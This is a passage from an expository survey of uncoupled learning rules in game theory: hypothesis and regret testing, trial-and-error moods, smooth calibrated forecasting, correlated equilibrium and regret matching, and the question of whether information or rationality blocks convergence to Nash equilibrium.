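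Convergence is guaranteed only with positive probability because the continuous-time result is local. Random choices may bring the players close enough to the equilibrium for the rule to lead them to it, but they may also take the players elsewhere. If the equilibrium attracted every path, convergence would be almost sure. The rule's step size also depends on the date, and its matrices still have to suit the game. By comparison, Germano and Lugosi's players converge almost surely in almost every game, using a rule that doesn't have to be chosen to fit the game.

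If a rule needs internally unstable components, its variables could grow without bound before the players get near equilibrium. Toonsi and Shamma add random noise and a damping term that is negligible when the variables are near zero and strong when they are large. This keeps the variables bounded, but it may create new rest points that are not equilibria.

### What blocked convergence in 2003

Toonsi and Shamma correctly attribute the 2003 theorem to uncoupledness and the limited state together, because dropping either restriction allows convergence near Jordan's game. The rule ẋ = x* − x converges there because it uses the other players' payoffs, and the forecast rule converges because it has internal variables.

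The title of the 2003 paper attributes the failure to uncoupledness alone, and Hart and Mas-Colell still describe uncoupledness in 2006 as a natural restriction on information. But their 2006 results, like Toonsi and Shamma's, suggest that memory matters, since players reach Nash equilibrium once they have some recall or memory as well as random experimentation. The disagreement is mostly about whether uncoupledness or the limit on memory is the natural restriction.

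The two kinds of memory, however, differ in size and in what they achieve. The finite-memory rule of 2006 needs an enormous number of states, but the same rule brings players from the prescribed starting state to an approximate equilibrium in every game whose payoffs are within a given bound. A forecast needs only one extra variable per action and leads smoothly to the exact equilibrium, but only if play starts nearby and the game suits the forecast's parameters. Choosing those parameters requires information about the other players' payoffs, such as whether they want to match or mismatch. For deterministic payoff-based rules, not having this information therefore matters again when a single rule has to work in all games.

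## Rules that stay near equilibrium most of the time

With random search, players do not need a rule fitted to the game, even if they see only their own payoffs. But random search usually also makes them leave equilibrium from time to time, so most of the rules in this section guarantee only that play is near equilibrium in all but a small share of rounds.

### Testing a hypothesis about the opponent

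In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Foster and Young studied players who each hold a hypothesis about how the others behave and replace it when the evidence goes against it. In the simplest version, a player supposes that his opponent uses the same mixed action in every round. He plays a smoothed best reply to it, so a small change in the hypothesis changes his behaviour only slightly. From time to time he records the opponent's actions for s rounds and compares their frequencies with the hypothesis. If the data are too improbable under it, he draws a new hypothesis at random from all the mixed actions the opponent could be using. Otherwise he keeps the old one.

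A player who changes his hypothesis also changes his behaviour, which may make his opponent's hypothesis about him false. The search continues until both players happen to hold nearly correct hypotheses at the same time. Each is then close to best-replying to the other's actual behaviour, and both hypotheses tend to pass their tests.

But a player will eventually reject even a correct hypothesis. Suppose he correctly hypothesizes that his opponent shows heads half the time, and rejects this hypothesis if the observed frequency differs from one half by more than 0.15. With tests of 100 rounds, he rejects it about once in 560 tests. With 400 rounds, he rejects it about once in a billion tests. Longer tests make departures from equilibrium rarer, but no fixed length rules them out.

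The player must observe his opponent's actions and store their recent frequencies, his hypothesis and a counter for the test. In the general version, hypotheses can describe whole repeated-game strategies, and the players' strategies form an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game at least 1 − ε of the time. Foster and Young add that if players adjust the parameters slowly over time, their behaviour converges in probability to the set of stage-game equilibria.

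*Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) describes a variant that also influences which equilibrium the players find. Players sometimes discard a hypothesis that has not failed, and they are less likely to do so when their payoff is higher. Play still approaches a set of approximate equilibria, but the extra exploration narrows that set.

### Regret testing

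The regret-testing rule of 2006 doesn't require a player to know that he has an opponent. Foster and Young describe a person with a shelf of hats, each containing h tickets labeled with his actions. Each hat represents one mixed action, and there is a hat for every mixed action whose probabilities are multiples of 1/h. A "day" consists of s rounds, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

1. In each round, the player draws a ticket from his current hat, takes the action it names and puts the ticket back.
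2. With a small probability λ, a telephone call distracts him, and he picks one of his actions with equal probability instead.
3. At the end of the day, he works out his average payoff when he was not on the phone, and the average payoff to each action when he was.
4. If some action earned more on the phone than the hat did, by more than a tolerance τ, he picks a new hat at random. Otherwise he keeps his hat for another day.

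The difference in step 4 estimates his regret, the amount he lost per round by not using that action all day. When he draws a new hat, he may favour hats that put weight on actions that did well, as long as every hat keeps some minimum probability γ of being drawn.

Suppose two players play matching pennies, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. Calls come in a tenth of all rounds, and the tolerance is 0.1. The first player's hat contains equal numbers of heads and tails, while 70 per cent of the second player's tickets are heads. The second player therefore shows heads 68 per cent of the time, calls included. The first player wins half the time with his hat but could win 68 per cent of the time by always playing heads. His regret is about 0.18, which exceeds the tolerance, so he changes hats. The second player has no regret, because heads and tails each win half the time against an opponent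 who mixes evenly.

The first player's hat was already the right one, so the players could not reach the equilibrium if only he ever changed hats. But suppose he draws a hat with 20 per cent heads. His regret is now about 0.29 and the second player's is about 0.16, so both will probably change hats at the end of the day, and they may both draw one with equal numbers of heads and tails.

The proof for two players generalises this example. From any pair of hats that is not an approximate equilibrium, the players reach a particular near-equilibrium pair within two days with probability at least γ³/8. If both have regrets, they can move there directly. If only one does, he can first draw a hat that gives the other a reason to move. The chance that a misleading day then makes either of them leave that pair is at most a·e^(−bs), where s is the length of the day and a and b do not depend on it.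 In the long run, the share of days away from equilibrium is at most 16a·e^(−bs)/γ⁵. Since γ depends only on the hats, a long enough day makes this share as small as desired.

The bounds in the proof are very conservative. For a two-by-two game and ε = 0.1, they give a tolerance of about 0.0002, hats of about 54,000 tickets and days of about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ rounds. These values are enough for the theorem, but Foster and Young do not show that players need them.

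The proof also does not show that one set of parameters works for every game. The step in which one player unsettles the other fails if the other has an action that is almost always nearly best, because he may then rarely have enough regret to move. If the action is exactly a best reply to everything, the failure is harmless, since he can keep playing it while his opponent adjusts. If it is not always exactly best, the proof requires the tolerance to be small compared with the most he can lose by playing it. Foster and Young found no game in which the rule fails for this reason, but they could not remove the condition.

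If the parameters tighten slowly, with smaller tolerances, larger hats and longer days in each successive stage, the players' behaviour converges in probability to the set of equilibria in every two-player game. Apart from his hat, a player with m actions keeps only 2m + 3 numbers: a payoff total and a count for each action, a payoff total and a count for rounds off the phone, and the current stage. Both players must be in the same stage, and the stage changes at random times, so they need a shared signal that does not come from their payoffs.

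### Why regret testers keep leaving

A player who uses regret testing knows only that his own regret was low in the latest testing period. Unlike players who follow Hart and Mas-Colell's finite-memory rule, he sees no shared pattern that would tell him whether his opponent's regret was low too. He therefore has to keep testing, and if the testing periods have a fixed length, an unlucky series of draws will eventually make him abandon a good mixed strategy.

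The share of time players spend at equilibrium depends on how long they stay there compared with how long they search. If a search takes 10,000 days on average and an equilibrium lasts a million, they are away from equilibrium on about 1 per cent of days. Continued testing also has an advantage over a frozen record, because a regret tester would notice the loss and search again if the opponent's payoffs changed.

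### Making the departures stop

Germano and Lugosi extended regret testing to almost all games with any number of players and showed how the departures from equilibrium can eventually stop. In their basic version, a player draws a new mixed action from all his mixed actions when his regret is high, and with a small probability even when it is low. Play can therefore always reach any region of mixed actions.

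With fixed parameters, the joint frequencies of play converge, but the limit may be a mixture of approximate equilibria. For example, players who want to match coins might spend half their time near (heads, heads) and half near (tails, tails). Their overall frequencies would then not match any Nash equilibrium, even though they were near one almost all the time.

To make the mixed actions themselves converge, the players tighten their tests in stages called regimes. Restarting the search in each regime would take them away from equilibrium again, so Germano and Lugosi make the search local. At the start of a regime, a player searches only near the mixed action he used at the end of the last one, and he returns to the full range only after a large regret. If regime l aims at a precision of 2^(−l), then in the tenth regime a player whose regret stays below about 0.01 changes none of his probabilities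 by more than about 0.03.

Each late enough regime l ends away from equilibrium with probability at most 2^(−l). These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many regimes end away from equilibrium. In the earlier example, players abandon equilibrium with probability 1/t in round t. Those probabilities add up to infinity, and the players keep leaving equilibrium forever.

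To handle the exceptional games, each player adds a small random number to each of his payoffs before play begins, then plays using the altered payoffs. The altered game is almost surely not exceptional, and its equilibria are approximate equilibria of the original game.

In the version for players who see only their own payoffs, each player tries every action in a few randomly chosen rounds of each test period. The number of trials grows roughly as the cube root of the period's length, so a period of a million rounds contains on the order of 100 trials of each action. As the periods get longer, the share of rounds spent on trials shrinks toward zero, but players never stop making them.

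### Moods as memory

Regret testing relies on averages over many rounds. Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, gave a rule that needs no averages, for games with a pure equilibrium. A player again sees only his own payoffs. He remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and one of four moods:

| Mood | What the player does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Repeats his benchmark action, but tries another with a small probability ε | Adopts the new action if it earns more than his benchmark. If his payoff changes although he did not experiment, he becomes hopeful after a rise and watchful after a fall |
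| Watchful | Repeats his benchmark action | Becomes discontent if his payoff is still below the benchmark, content if it is back to normal, and hopeful if it is above |
| Hopeful | Repeats his benchmark action | Becomes content with a higher benchmark if his payoff is still up, content with the old one if it is back to normal, and watchful if it is below |
| Discontent | Picks an action at random | Becomes content with some probability and takes the current action and payoff as his new benchmarks; otherwise stays discontent |

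A player's mood holds information that his current payoff alone does not. A watchful player, for instance, remembers that his payoff fell in the last round although he did not change his action, so another player must have changed theirs. By waiting one round, he can distinguish a brief experiment by another player from a lasting change.

In the three-player game where players with 1-recall got stuck, for example, everyone gets 6 if all three play γ, which is the only pure equilibrium. Suppose they are content at (α, β, α), where player 1 gets 0 and the others get 4. If player 1 tries γ, he gets 1 and adopts it. The other two players' payoffs drop to 3, so they become watchful and, a round later, discontent. They then pick actions at random, and if both play γ and become content, all three are at the equilibrium. Under the 1-recall rule, players 2 and 3 would have kept their actions, but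 here a lower payoff is enough to make them try others.

A single experiment does not destroy the equilibrium. If player 1 tries α at (γ, γ, γ), everyone gets 0, and players 2 and 3 become watchful. When he goes back to γ in the next round, they get 6 again and are content. They become discontent only if he experiments twice in a row.

Young proves that this difference holds in general. From a state that is not an equilibrium, one suitable experiment starts a change, and such an experiment has a probability of order ε. Players leave an equilibrium for more than a moment only if at least two experiments happen close together, which has a probability of order ε² or less. If ε is 0.01, the first event happens in roughly one round in 100, and the second in roughly one in 10,000 or fewer. For any δ > 0, the players are at a pure equilibrium in at least a fraction 1 − δ of all rounds if they experiment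 rarely enough.

The theorem requires the game to be interdependent, meaning that whatever the players are doing, any group of them can change the payoff of somebody outside the group. This means discontent can spread to everyone. All games without payoff ties are interdependent, and Talebi notes that two-player games do not need the condition.

A simpler rule, in which players try new actions and keep those that give higher payoffs, works only in a narrower class of games. In these games, from every combination of actions, a sequence of best replies by one player at a time leads to a pure equilibrium. The three-player game is not in this class.

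When a game has several pure equilibria, how likely discontented players are to calm down affects which one they play most often. Talebi simulated a game with two pure equilibria, one paying both players 2 and the other paying them 1 and 4. Under three different formulas for that probability, the players spent about 47, 72 and 13 per cent of their time in equilibrium at the first one.

In a given game, each player needs only finitely many states. With four moods, three actions and payoffs of 0 or 1, there are at most 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations of mood, benchmark action and benchmark payoff. A single machine for all games would need more states, because it would have to store any payoff that might occur.

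### How far players can get with payoffs alone

Babichenko showed in 2012 that no completely uncoupled rule makes play converge almost surely to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. He also showed that there is a completely uncoupled rule under which play converges almost surely to an ε-equilibrium.

In the 2010 working paper, Babichenko considers only rules with finite memory, but shows that they cannot even make the share of rounds at a pure equilibrium tend to one. The published result also covers unlimited memory but rules out only the stronger kind of convergence, so neither result implies the other. Babichenko also states in the working paper that the rule for ε-equilibria has finite memory and that, with probability one, the players are at an ε-equilibrium in every round from some time on.

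A small example shows one obstacle to settling on an exact equilibrium. Two players each get 1 if their coins match and 0 if they do not. Raising the first player's payoff for showing tails against heads to 2 destroys the equilibrium at (heads, heads) but not the one at (tails, tails). If the players could settle on (heads, heads) in the original game without ever having played (tails, heads), they would be just as likely to do so in the altered game, because every payoff they received would be the same in both. So the first player must have tried tails against heads before they settle. But he cannot directly see when he has done so, because he knows that tails earned 0 on one occasion and 1 on another, but not what the other coin showed.

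A player could keep checking other actions, but then play would never settle on an exact pure equilibrium. It could still stay at an approximate one, called an ε-equilibrium. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and two players at a pure equilibrium each try other actions in 1 per cent of rounds, neither could gain more than 0.02 by changing his behaviour. Tolerating these experiments does not by itself ensure that play stays near equilibrium, since regret testers can also experiment at an ε-equilibrium and still leave it.

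The positive results above are consistent with this limit. Young's players can make the share of rounds at a pure equilibrium as close to one as they like, but this share does not tend to one if they experiment at a fixed rate. Under the rule of Germano and Lugosi, the mixed actions converge, but the players never stop experimenting, and they may approach a mixed equilibrium even if the game also has a pure one. When players see everyone's actions, by contrast, finite memory is enough for play to settle permanently on a pure equilibrium, as Babichenko showed with the automata described earlier.

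### Forecasts that everyone shares

Foster and Hart return to players who see one another's actions and replace the random search with forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which he forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. No forecaster can guarantee calibration if someone who sees the forecast can control the weather. That person can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent, so that every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

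For each round, smooth calibration compares the average forecast with the average outcome over all rounds with similar forecasts, giving more weight to the more similar ones. The score is the average size of these differences over all rounds. Against the hostile weather-maker, a forecaster could alternate between 50.01 and 49.99 per cent. It would then rain every second day, so the forecaster would be badly calibrated in the ordinary sense but almost perfectly calibrated in the smooth sense.

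That trick works only against this particular opponent. Foster and Hart construct a procedure that keeps the score below any chosen level against every opponent. The procedure is deterministic and stationary, and it uses only the forecasts and outcomes of the last R rounds, for some fixed R.

All players run the same procedure, which forecasts a mixed action for every player. Each player then plays a near-best reply to the forecast, and this reply varies smoothly with the forecast. Let g(c) be the mixed actions they play when the forecast is c. Because the replies vary smoothly, the players play roughly g(c) whenever the forecast is close to c. If g(c) were far from c, those forecasts would be wrong on average, so a smoothly calibrated procedure can make them only rarely. In most rounds, then, the forecast is close to how the players actually behave. Each is therefore nearly best-replying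 to the others, so their behaviour is an approximate equilibrium.

In matching pennies, for example, suppose the forecast is that the first player shows heads with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.5. The second player wants to mismatch, so he shows tails almost every time. This makes the forecast for him wrong, so the procedure cannot keep making it. If the forecast is 0.5 for both, both players can follow it without regret.

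The argument needs the forecasts to be deterministic, because players who each ran a randomised procedure separately would respond to different forecasts. It also needs smooth calibration, because the players react to the forecasts just as the weather-maker does. An earlier result of Foster and Vohra, which uses ordinary calibration and a separate forecaster for each player, shows only that the joint frequencies of play converge to correlated equilibria, a broader class in which players' actions may depend on one another.

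The forecasting procedure has finite recall, but the game rule does not, because the next forecast depends on the last R forecasts, which do not appear in the record of play. Each player therefore stores R action combinations and R forecasts, which Foster and Hart count as a memory of size 2R. Adding a dummy player who announces the forecast as his action in every round would restore finite recall. With probability one, the players' behaviour is an ε-equilibrium in a fraction of at least 1 − ε of all rounds in the long run, in every game whose payoffs lie within a given bound.

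Foster and Hart acknowledge that an exhaustive search achieves the same result with much less memory. As in the deterministic search for pure equilibria, the players go through an agreed list and use their actions to signal whether each entry suits them. Here the list contains mixed-action combinations and is fine enough to include an ε-equilibrium of every game. Once all the players approve an entry, they play it forever. Each player has to remember only the current entry and the last combination of actions. Smooth calibration is therefore useful mainly for proving that players who forecast and reply to their forecasts can stay near equilibrium, rather than for saving memory.

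| Rule | What a player observes | What he stores | What the rule guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis testing, simplest version | The opponent's actions | A hypothesis, recent frequencies and a counter | Near equilibrium most of the time |
| Regret testing, fixed parameters | His own payoffs | A hat, and two numbers per action plus two | For two players, an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every late date, apart from the excluded games |
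| Germano and Lugosi's version | His own payoffs | Mixed actions, the regime and averages over ever longer periods | Mixed actions converge to an exact equilibrium in almost all games |
| Trial and error | His own payoffs | A mood, a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff | A pure equilibrium in at least 1 − δ of rounds, in interdependent games that have one |
| Smooth calibrated learning | Everyone's actions | The last R action combinations and R forecasts | An ε-equilibrium in at least 1 − ε of rounds |

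The rules also differ in how much the players must arrange in advance. Trial-and-error learning requires no common record or test period. Regret testers must begin and end their days together, although Foster and Young allow them to differ in how many days of payoffs they examine and how readily they act on a regret. Germano and Lugosi's players must also change regimes together, and Talebi conjectures that their rule would fail if they changed at different times. Smooth calibrated learning requires the most coordination, because all players must make the same forecast in every round. Foster and Hart see this as reflecting a general law that coordination must enter either through the equilibrium concept, as with correlated equilibria, or through the process that leads to equilibrium.

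## Is the obstacle information or rationality?

Hart and Mas-Colell drew a broad conclusion from their 2003 theorem: players fail to reach Nash equilibrium because they do not know one another's payoffs, and their pursuit of higher payoffs is not to blame. Their argument has three premises:

1. The earlier failures, from Shapley's game onwards, involve players who adjust in ways that raise their own payoffs. Examples are fictitious play, best-reply and better-reply rules and the replicator dynamic.
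2. All these rules are uncoupled, because a player needs only his own payoff function to tell which changes are improvements.
3. The 2003 proof does not assume that players try to improve. It applies even to smooth uncoupled rules that move players towards lower payoffs.

Uncoupledness is therefore enough to produce the failure, given the theorem's other conditions. In their introduction, Hart and Mas-Colell attribute the impossibility "only" to the informational requirement, but in their discussion they make the weaker claim that rationality assumptions are "not necessarily" behind the earlier failures. In 2012, they returned to the stronger version and wrote that the failure is "not due to some aspect of the adaptive property".

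The second premise holds if players judge improvements against the others' current play. A player who knew the others' payoffs could instead respond to where they were heading. In Jordan's game, let uᵢ again be the amount by which player i's probability of heads exceeds 1/2. Under gradient play u̇₁ = −u₂, and the players spiral outwards. Now suppose each player looks one unit of time ahead, so that u̇₁ = −(u₂ + u̇₂), and likewise round the circle. Players who know one another's payoffs can solve the three equations together, which gives

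u̇₁ = −(u₁ + u₂ − u₃)/2

and similar formulas for the other two. Player 1's velocity now depends on his own position, which uncoupledness does not allow here, and players who start near the equilibrium converge to it. Under the forecast rule of Shamma and Arslan, players estimate u̇₂ from a record of past payoffs. Here they can calculate it and need no record. The example supports Hart and Mas-Colell, because players who pursue payoffs in the same way succeed once they have the missing information.

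### Enough to cause failure, but not the only cause

Uncoupledness prevents convergence only when players also forget past play. Players who recall two rounds can find every kind of pure equilibrium that players who recall only one round miss, even though they start out knowing no more about one another's payoffs.

One can still describe the obstacle as a lack of information. Under the two-round rule, when a combination of actions keeps repeating, every player can infer that all the players are best-replying, which nobody could work out from his own payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that a larger state lets players transmit more information. On this reading, the obstacle is what players cannot find out during play, which depends on both their memory and what they know at the start.

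Full information does not always remove the obstacle. In the degenerate game of Milionis and colleagues, continuous memoryless rules fail even when players know all the payoffs. For nondegenerate games, *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes a rule that always succeeds. The players choose one equilibrium z. In each step, the state x moves straight towards z by |z′ − x|/k, where z′ is the equilibrium nearest to x and k is a large number. Play gets steadily closer to z and stops early only if another equilibrium lies in its path.

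Players who follow this rule remember nothing and do not try to raise their payoffs. But they must know every player's payoffs to find z, and they must agree on the same z. Finding it may take a very long time. In nondegenerate games, then, knowing the other players' payoffs can replace memory.

### The same problem in markets and mechanisms

Hart and Mas-Colell support the informational reading with two parallels from economics, the first of which concerns prices. If each price changes in proportion to the excess demand for that good alone (demand minus supply at current prices), prices need not reach equilibrium when there are more than two goods. *Effective Price Mechanisms* (Saari and Simon, 1978) considers processes similar to Newton's method, which do converge. These use the excess demands for all goods and the rates at which they change with each price. With ten goods, there are about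 a hundred such rates. The paper shows that no process can converge with substantially less information.

Saari (1985), in *Iterative Price Mechanisms*, later studied processes that adjust prices step by step. If such a process uses only a finite amount of information about total excess demand, it fails to find an equilibrium in some economies, even with two goods.

Newton-type methods also work in games, but they make each player's movement depend on everyone's payoffs. The parallel with Saari and Simon is loose, because they limit how much information a process uses, whereas uncoupledness limits whose payoffs a player may use.

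The second parallel, with mechanism design (the study of rules for making collective decisions), is closer. Leonid Hurwicz's "privacy-preserving" condition requires each participant to act only on his own characteristics and the messages he receives, but it allows participants to tell one another everything. Uncoupled players can likewise reveal their payoffs through their actions, provided they can store what they learn.

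### How a little rationality can block convergence

The rules that find a pure equilibrium in every game rely on blind search. Under the two-round rule, a player who randomises gives every action the same probability, however badly it has done. Hart and Mas-Colell consider restricting players' experiments to actions that seem promising, such as those that would have earned more in the last round or over the whole past. They point out that even a much weaker requirement, never choosing the currently worst action, makes convergence to Nash equilibrium impossible in general.

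Their example is Jordan's game. With only two actions, a player who avoids the worse one must choose the better one, so he always best-replies. Suppose players judge their actions against the last round, and write H for heads and T for tails. From (H, H, T), play runs through

(H, H, T), (T, H, T), (T, H, H), (T, T, H), (H, T, H), (H, T, T)

and back to the start. The players never show (H, H, H) or (T, T, T), although at equilibrium each of these occurs in one round out of eight. If they start at one of those two combinations, they alternate between them forever.

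Neither memory nor knowledge of the others' payoffs would help, because the requirement determines each player's action whatever he remembers or knows. In this example, a rationality condition is therefore harder to overcome than uncoupledness, which players can overcome with memory.

One might object that the requirement isn't really mild, since it leaves players with two actions no choice. It can also do harm when players have three actions. In the extended version of matching pennies described earlier, γ is always the worst action against α or β, so players who start without γ never find the equilibrium in which each gets 9. They may still reach the equilibrium in which both mix evenly between α and β, but there each gets only 1.5 on average.

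A better objection is that the effect depends on what players compare their actions with. Foster and Hart's players choose near-best replies to a shared forecast and are close to equilibrium in most rounds. If the forecast is a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player uses in it are equally good, so he can randomise among them without choosing a worse one. Pursuing higher payoffs is therefore compatible with Nash equilibrium in this approximate sense. In Jordan's game, players try to improve on the last round, and this fails because the others are about to change their actions too.

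Hart and Mas-Colell themselves conclude in 2006 that "exhaustive experimentation" is a key ingredient of the rules that converge, which is hard to reconcile with the view that information is the only obstacle. Hart's lecture *Dynamics and Equilibrium* (2008) states the negative result more carefully, saying that no general and "natural" dynamics lead to Nash equilibrium. Natural dynamics must be adaptive, simple and efficient, and uncoupledness is one part of simplicity. Hart excludes exhaustive search, mediators, fully rational learning and schemes in which players announce their private information and compute an equilibrium together. He calls the two-round rule simple but counts its exhaustive search against it. In this version of the result, the obstacle is a combination of requirements, one of which concerns how players pursue their payoffs.

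### Being in equilibrium and getting there

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) showed in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that players' pure strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each player is rational, knows his own payoff function and knows what the others have chosen, because each choice is then a best reply to the others. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs, or even that the others are rational.

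Hart and Mas-Colell observe that a player following an uncoupled rule uses exactly this information, his own payoffs and everyone's current play, but that is not enough to bring him to equilibrium. They conclude that converging to an equilibrium demands more than being at one.

The gap arises because Aumann and Brandenburger's players know the others' choices when they make their own, whereas players in a repeated game know only what the others did last, and the others may be about to change. In matching pennies, no pair of definite choices meets the three conditions, because a rational loser who knew the other's choice would have turned his coin over. The conditions don't explain how players reach an equilibrium, because they describe players who are already in one.

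For mixed equilibria, the others' payoffs can matter even without dynamics. Aumann and Brandenburger treat a mixed strategy as a conjecture. If the first player shows heads "with probability 1/2", this describes the second player's belief about him, and he need not toss a coin. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoff functions and each other's conjectures, and know that both are rational. The second player needs to know the first player's payoffs to work out which actions a rational opponent might choose. If players do randomise deliberately, their own payoffs are again the only ones they need to know, but they must also know one another's probabilities, which they cannot observe directly.

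### Correlated equilibrium

Uncoupled players can reach a different kind of equilibrium in every game. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing, with the payoffs that Hart uses for the game of Chicken:

| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| **Go** | 6, 3 | 0, 0 |

A traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time. A driver who sees red knows the other will go, so he gets 3 by stopping and would get 0 by going. A driver who sees green gets 6 by going and would get 5 by stopping. Both are therefore better off obeying the light. But their joint behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium, which requires the drivers to choose independently. If each independently went half the time, they would collide in a quarter of rounds.

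Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players first receive signals that do not affect their payoffs. Formally, it is a probability distribution π over action combinations s such that, for every player i and any two of his actions j and k,

Σ π(s)·[uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(j, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0.

The sum runs over all combinations in which he plays j, and s₋ᵢ lists the others' actions. In words, a player whose signal is to play j cannot gain on average by playing k instead. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

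A traffic light only switches between the two pure Nash equilibria, but private signals can raise the drivers' combined payoff. Suppose a device chooses (stop, stop), (stop, go) or (go, stop) with probability 1/3 each and tells each driver only his own part. A driver told to stop thinks the other is equally likely to stop or go, so he expects 4 from stopping and 3 from going. A driver told to go knows the other will stop, so he does better by going. Both therefore obey, and each gets 14/3 on average, about 4.67. The drivers' payoffs add up to 9 in every Nash equilibrium of this game, including the mixed one, so no mixture of Nash equilibria can give both of them this much.

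The six-step cycle in Jordan's game also has the frequencies of a correlated equilibrium. When a player shows heads, the next player shows tails two times out of three, and when he shows tails, the next player shows heads two times out of three. No player would have gained by showing tails every time he showed heads, or heads every time he showed tails. Each player earns an average of 2/3 per round, compared with 1/2 at the Nash equilibrium.

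### Regret matching

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) gives an uncoupled rule that leads to correlated equilibria in every finite game. Suppose a player used action j in the last round. For every other action k, he works out how much higher his average payoff over all past rounds would have been if he had played k every time he played j. His regret R(j, k) is this difference if it is positive, and zero otherwise. He switches to each k with probability R(j, k)/μ and otherwise repeats j. The constant μ must be large enough that he always has some chance of repeating his action.

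For the two drivers, any μ above 3 works, so suppose μ is 4. After ten rounds, one driver has gone six times. The other driver stopped in four of those rounds, and they collided in the other two. If the first driver had stopped all six times, he would have got 1 less in each of the four rounds and 3 more in each of the two, for a total gain of 2. His regret is 2/10 = 0.2. If he went in the last round, he now stops with probability 0.2/4, or 5 per cent.

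Suppose he goes again. If they collide, his total possible gain rises to 5 and his regret to 5/11, so the probability that he stops next time rises to about 11 per cent. If the other driver stops instead, the total falls to 1 and the probability to about 2 per cent. He never needs to know the other driver's payoff from a collision.

If all players follow this rule, their joint frequencies converge almost surely to the set of correlated equilibria. Each regret is the positive part of the sum in the definition above, with observed frequencies in place of π, so the inequalities hold in the limit when all regrets tend to zero.

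To see why the regrets shrink, consider a related rule that Hart and Mas-Colell analyse first, using a theorem by David Blackwell. Let R₁ be the driver's regret for going when he could have stopped, and R₂ his regret for stopping when he could have gone. He goes with a probability g for which g·R₁ = (1 − g)·R₂. If stopping would earn him d more than going in the coming round, the round adds g·d on average to the total behind R₁ and subtracts (1 − g)·d from the total behind R₂. Weighted by the two regrets, these changes cancel:

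R₁·g·d − R₂·(1 − g)·d = 0.

This holds whatever the other driver does. Total regret then grows at most about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round tends to zero. Regret matching approximates this rule without computing g, because a player leaves each action at a rate proportional to his regret for it. The proof for regret matching is harder and depends on how all the players behave.

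The reluctance to switch is essential because it makes a player sometimes stay put. Otherwise, two players who want to match coins could keep switching at the same time and never match, like the deterministic players with 1-recall.

By the theorem, the frequencies of play converge to a set of equilibria, but they may keep moving near it without approaching any one equilibrium. They can stay inside the set from some round on only if play settles on a pure Nash equilibrium, because all regrets are zero inside the set and every player would repeat his last action forever. Hart and Mas-Colell later adapted the rule to players who see only their own payoffs and found that the adapted rule leads to approximate correlated equilibria.

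Regret matching weakens the case for either information or rationality as the obstacle. Its players do not know one another's payoffs and switch only to actions that would have given them higher payoffs in the past, yet their play still converges to correlated equilibrium. Hart (2005), in *Adaptive Heuristics*, sees such rules as a bridge between rational and behavioural views of play. Aumann showed in 1987 that players with common prior beliefs play a correlated equilibrium if their rationality is common knowledge, and players who merely follow their regrets produce similar long-run frequencies.

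### A law of coordination?

In a 2003 footnote, Hart and Mas-Colell summed up the contrast as a "Coordination Conservation Law", which says that if an equilibrium involves no coordination, the process that leads to it must. They proposed the law "cum grano salis" (with a grain of salt), but Hart repeats it without that qualification in *Nash Equilibrium and Dynamics* (2008). Correlated equilibrium allows players to coordinate through signals, while Nash equilibrium requires them to act independently, so the law implies that players can reach Nash equilibrium only through a process that involves coordination.

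Several of the successful rules fit this description. Under the two-round rule, all players test a combination in the same round. The best evidence comes from forecasting, where separate calibrated forecasts are enough for correlated equilibria, but Foster and Hart need a shared forecast to keep players near Nash equilibrium. They note that a "central bureau of statistics" could supply it.

But nobody has defined the coordination that the law refers to, so it is unclear what would refute it. Young's trial-and-error players share no record and no test dates, yet they spend most of their time at a pure Nash equilibrium in interdependent games. A defender of the law could say that they coordinate by changing one another's payoffs, but in that sense almost any process in which players react to one another is coordinated. Regret matching also uses something shared, the history of play, even though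 its target already allows for coordination. Without a definition, the law is only a useful reminder to check what a new rule makes players arrange in advance.

Another possible explanation is that the two sets of equilibria have different shapes. Correlated equilibria are the solutions of finitely many linear inequalities, so any average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. Nash equilibria are the fixed points of a nonlinear map, and an average of two is usually not a Nash equilibrium. For example, the traffic light is an average of two Nash equilibria but is not a Nash equilibrium itself. Hart and Mas-Colell think this difference is certainly related to the contrast between the two concepts but probably does not fully explain it.

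## How long the search takes, and whether computation is a further obstacle

Most of the rules that work in every game do so only eventually, which in a large game can be too late to be of practical use. If n players have two actions each and only one of the 2ⁿ action combinations is a pure equilibrium, players who follow the two-round rule need about 2ⁿ + 4ⁿ rounds on average to play it twice in a row. For ten players this is about a million rounds, or 12 days at one round per second. For 30 players it is about 37 billion years. The deterministic search with three rounds of recall needs at most about 3 × 2ⁿ rounds, which is still about a century for 30 players.

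Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, point out that the known uncoupled rules that lead to Nash equilibrium all rely on exhaustive search. Someone might still find a faster rule, so showing that players cannot avoid a long search requires a proof that covers every uncoupled rule.

### Actions as messages

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each of them holds only part of the input. Alice knows x and Bob knows y. A protocol determines what each of them sends next, based on their own input and the messages so far. A protocol is measured by the number of bits they exchange on its worst possible input. Private calculation doesn't count. The communication complexity of the problem is the number for the best protocol.

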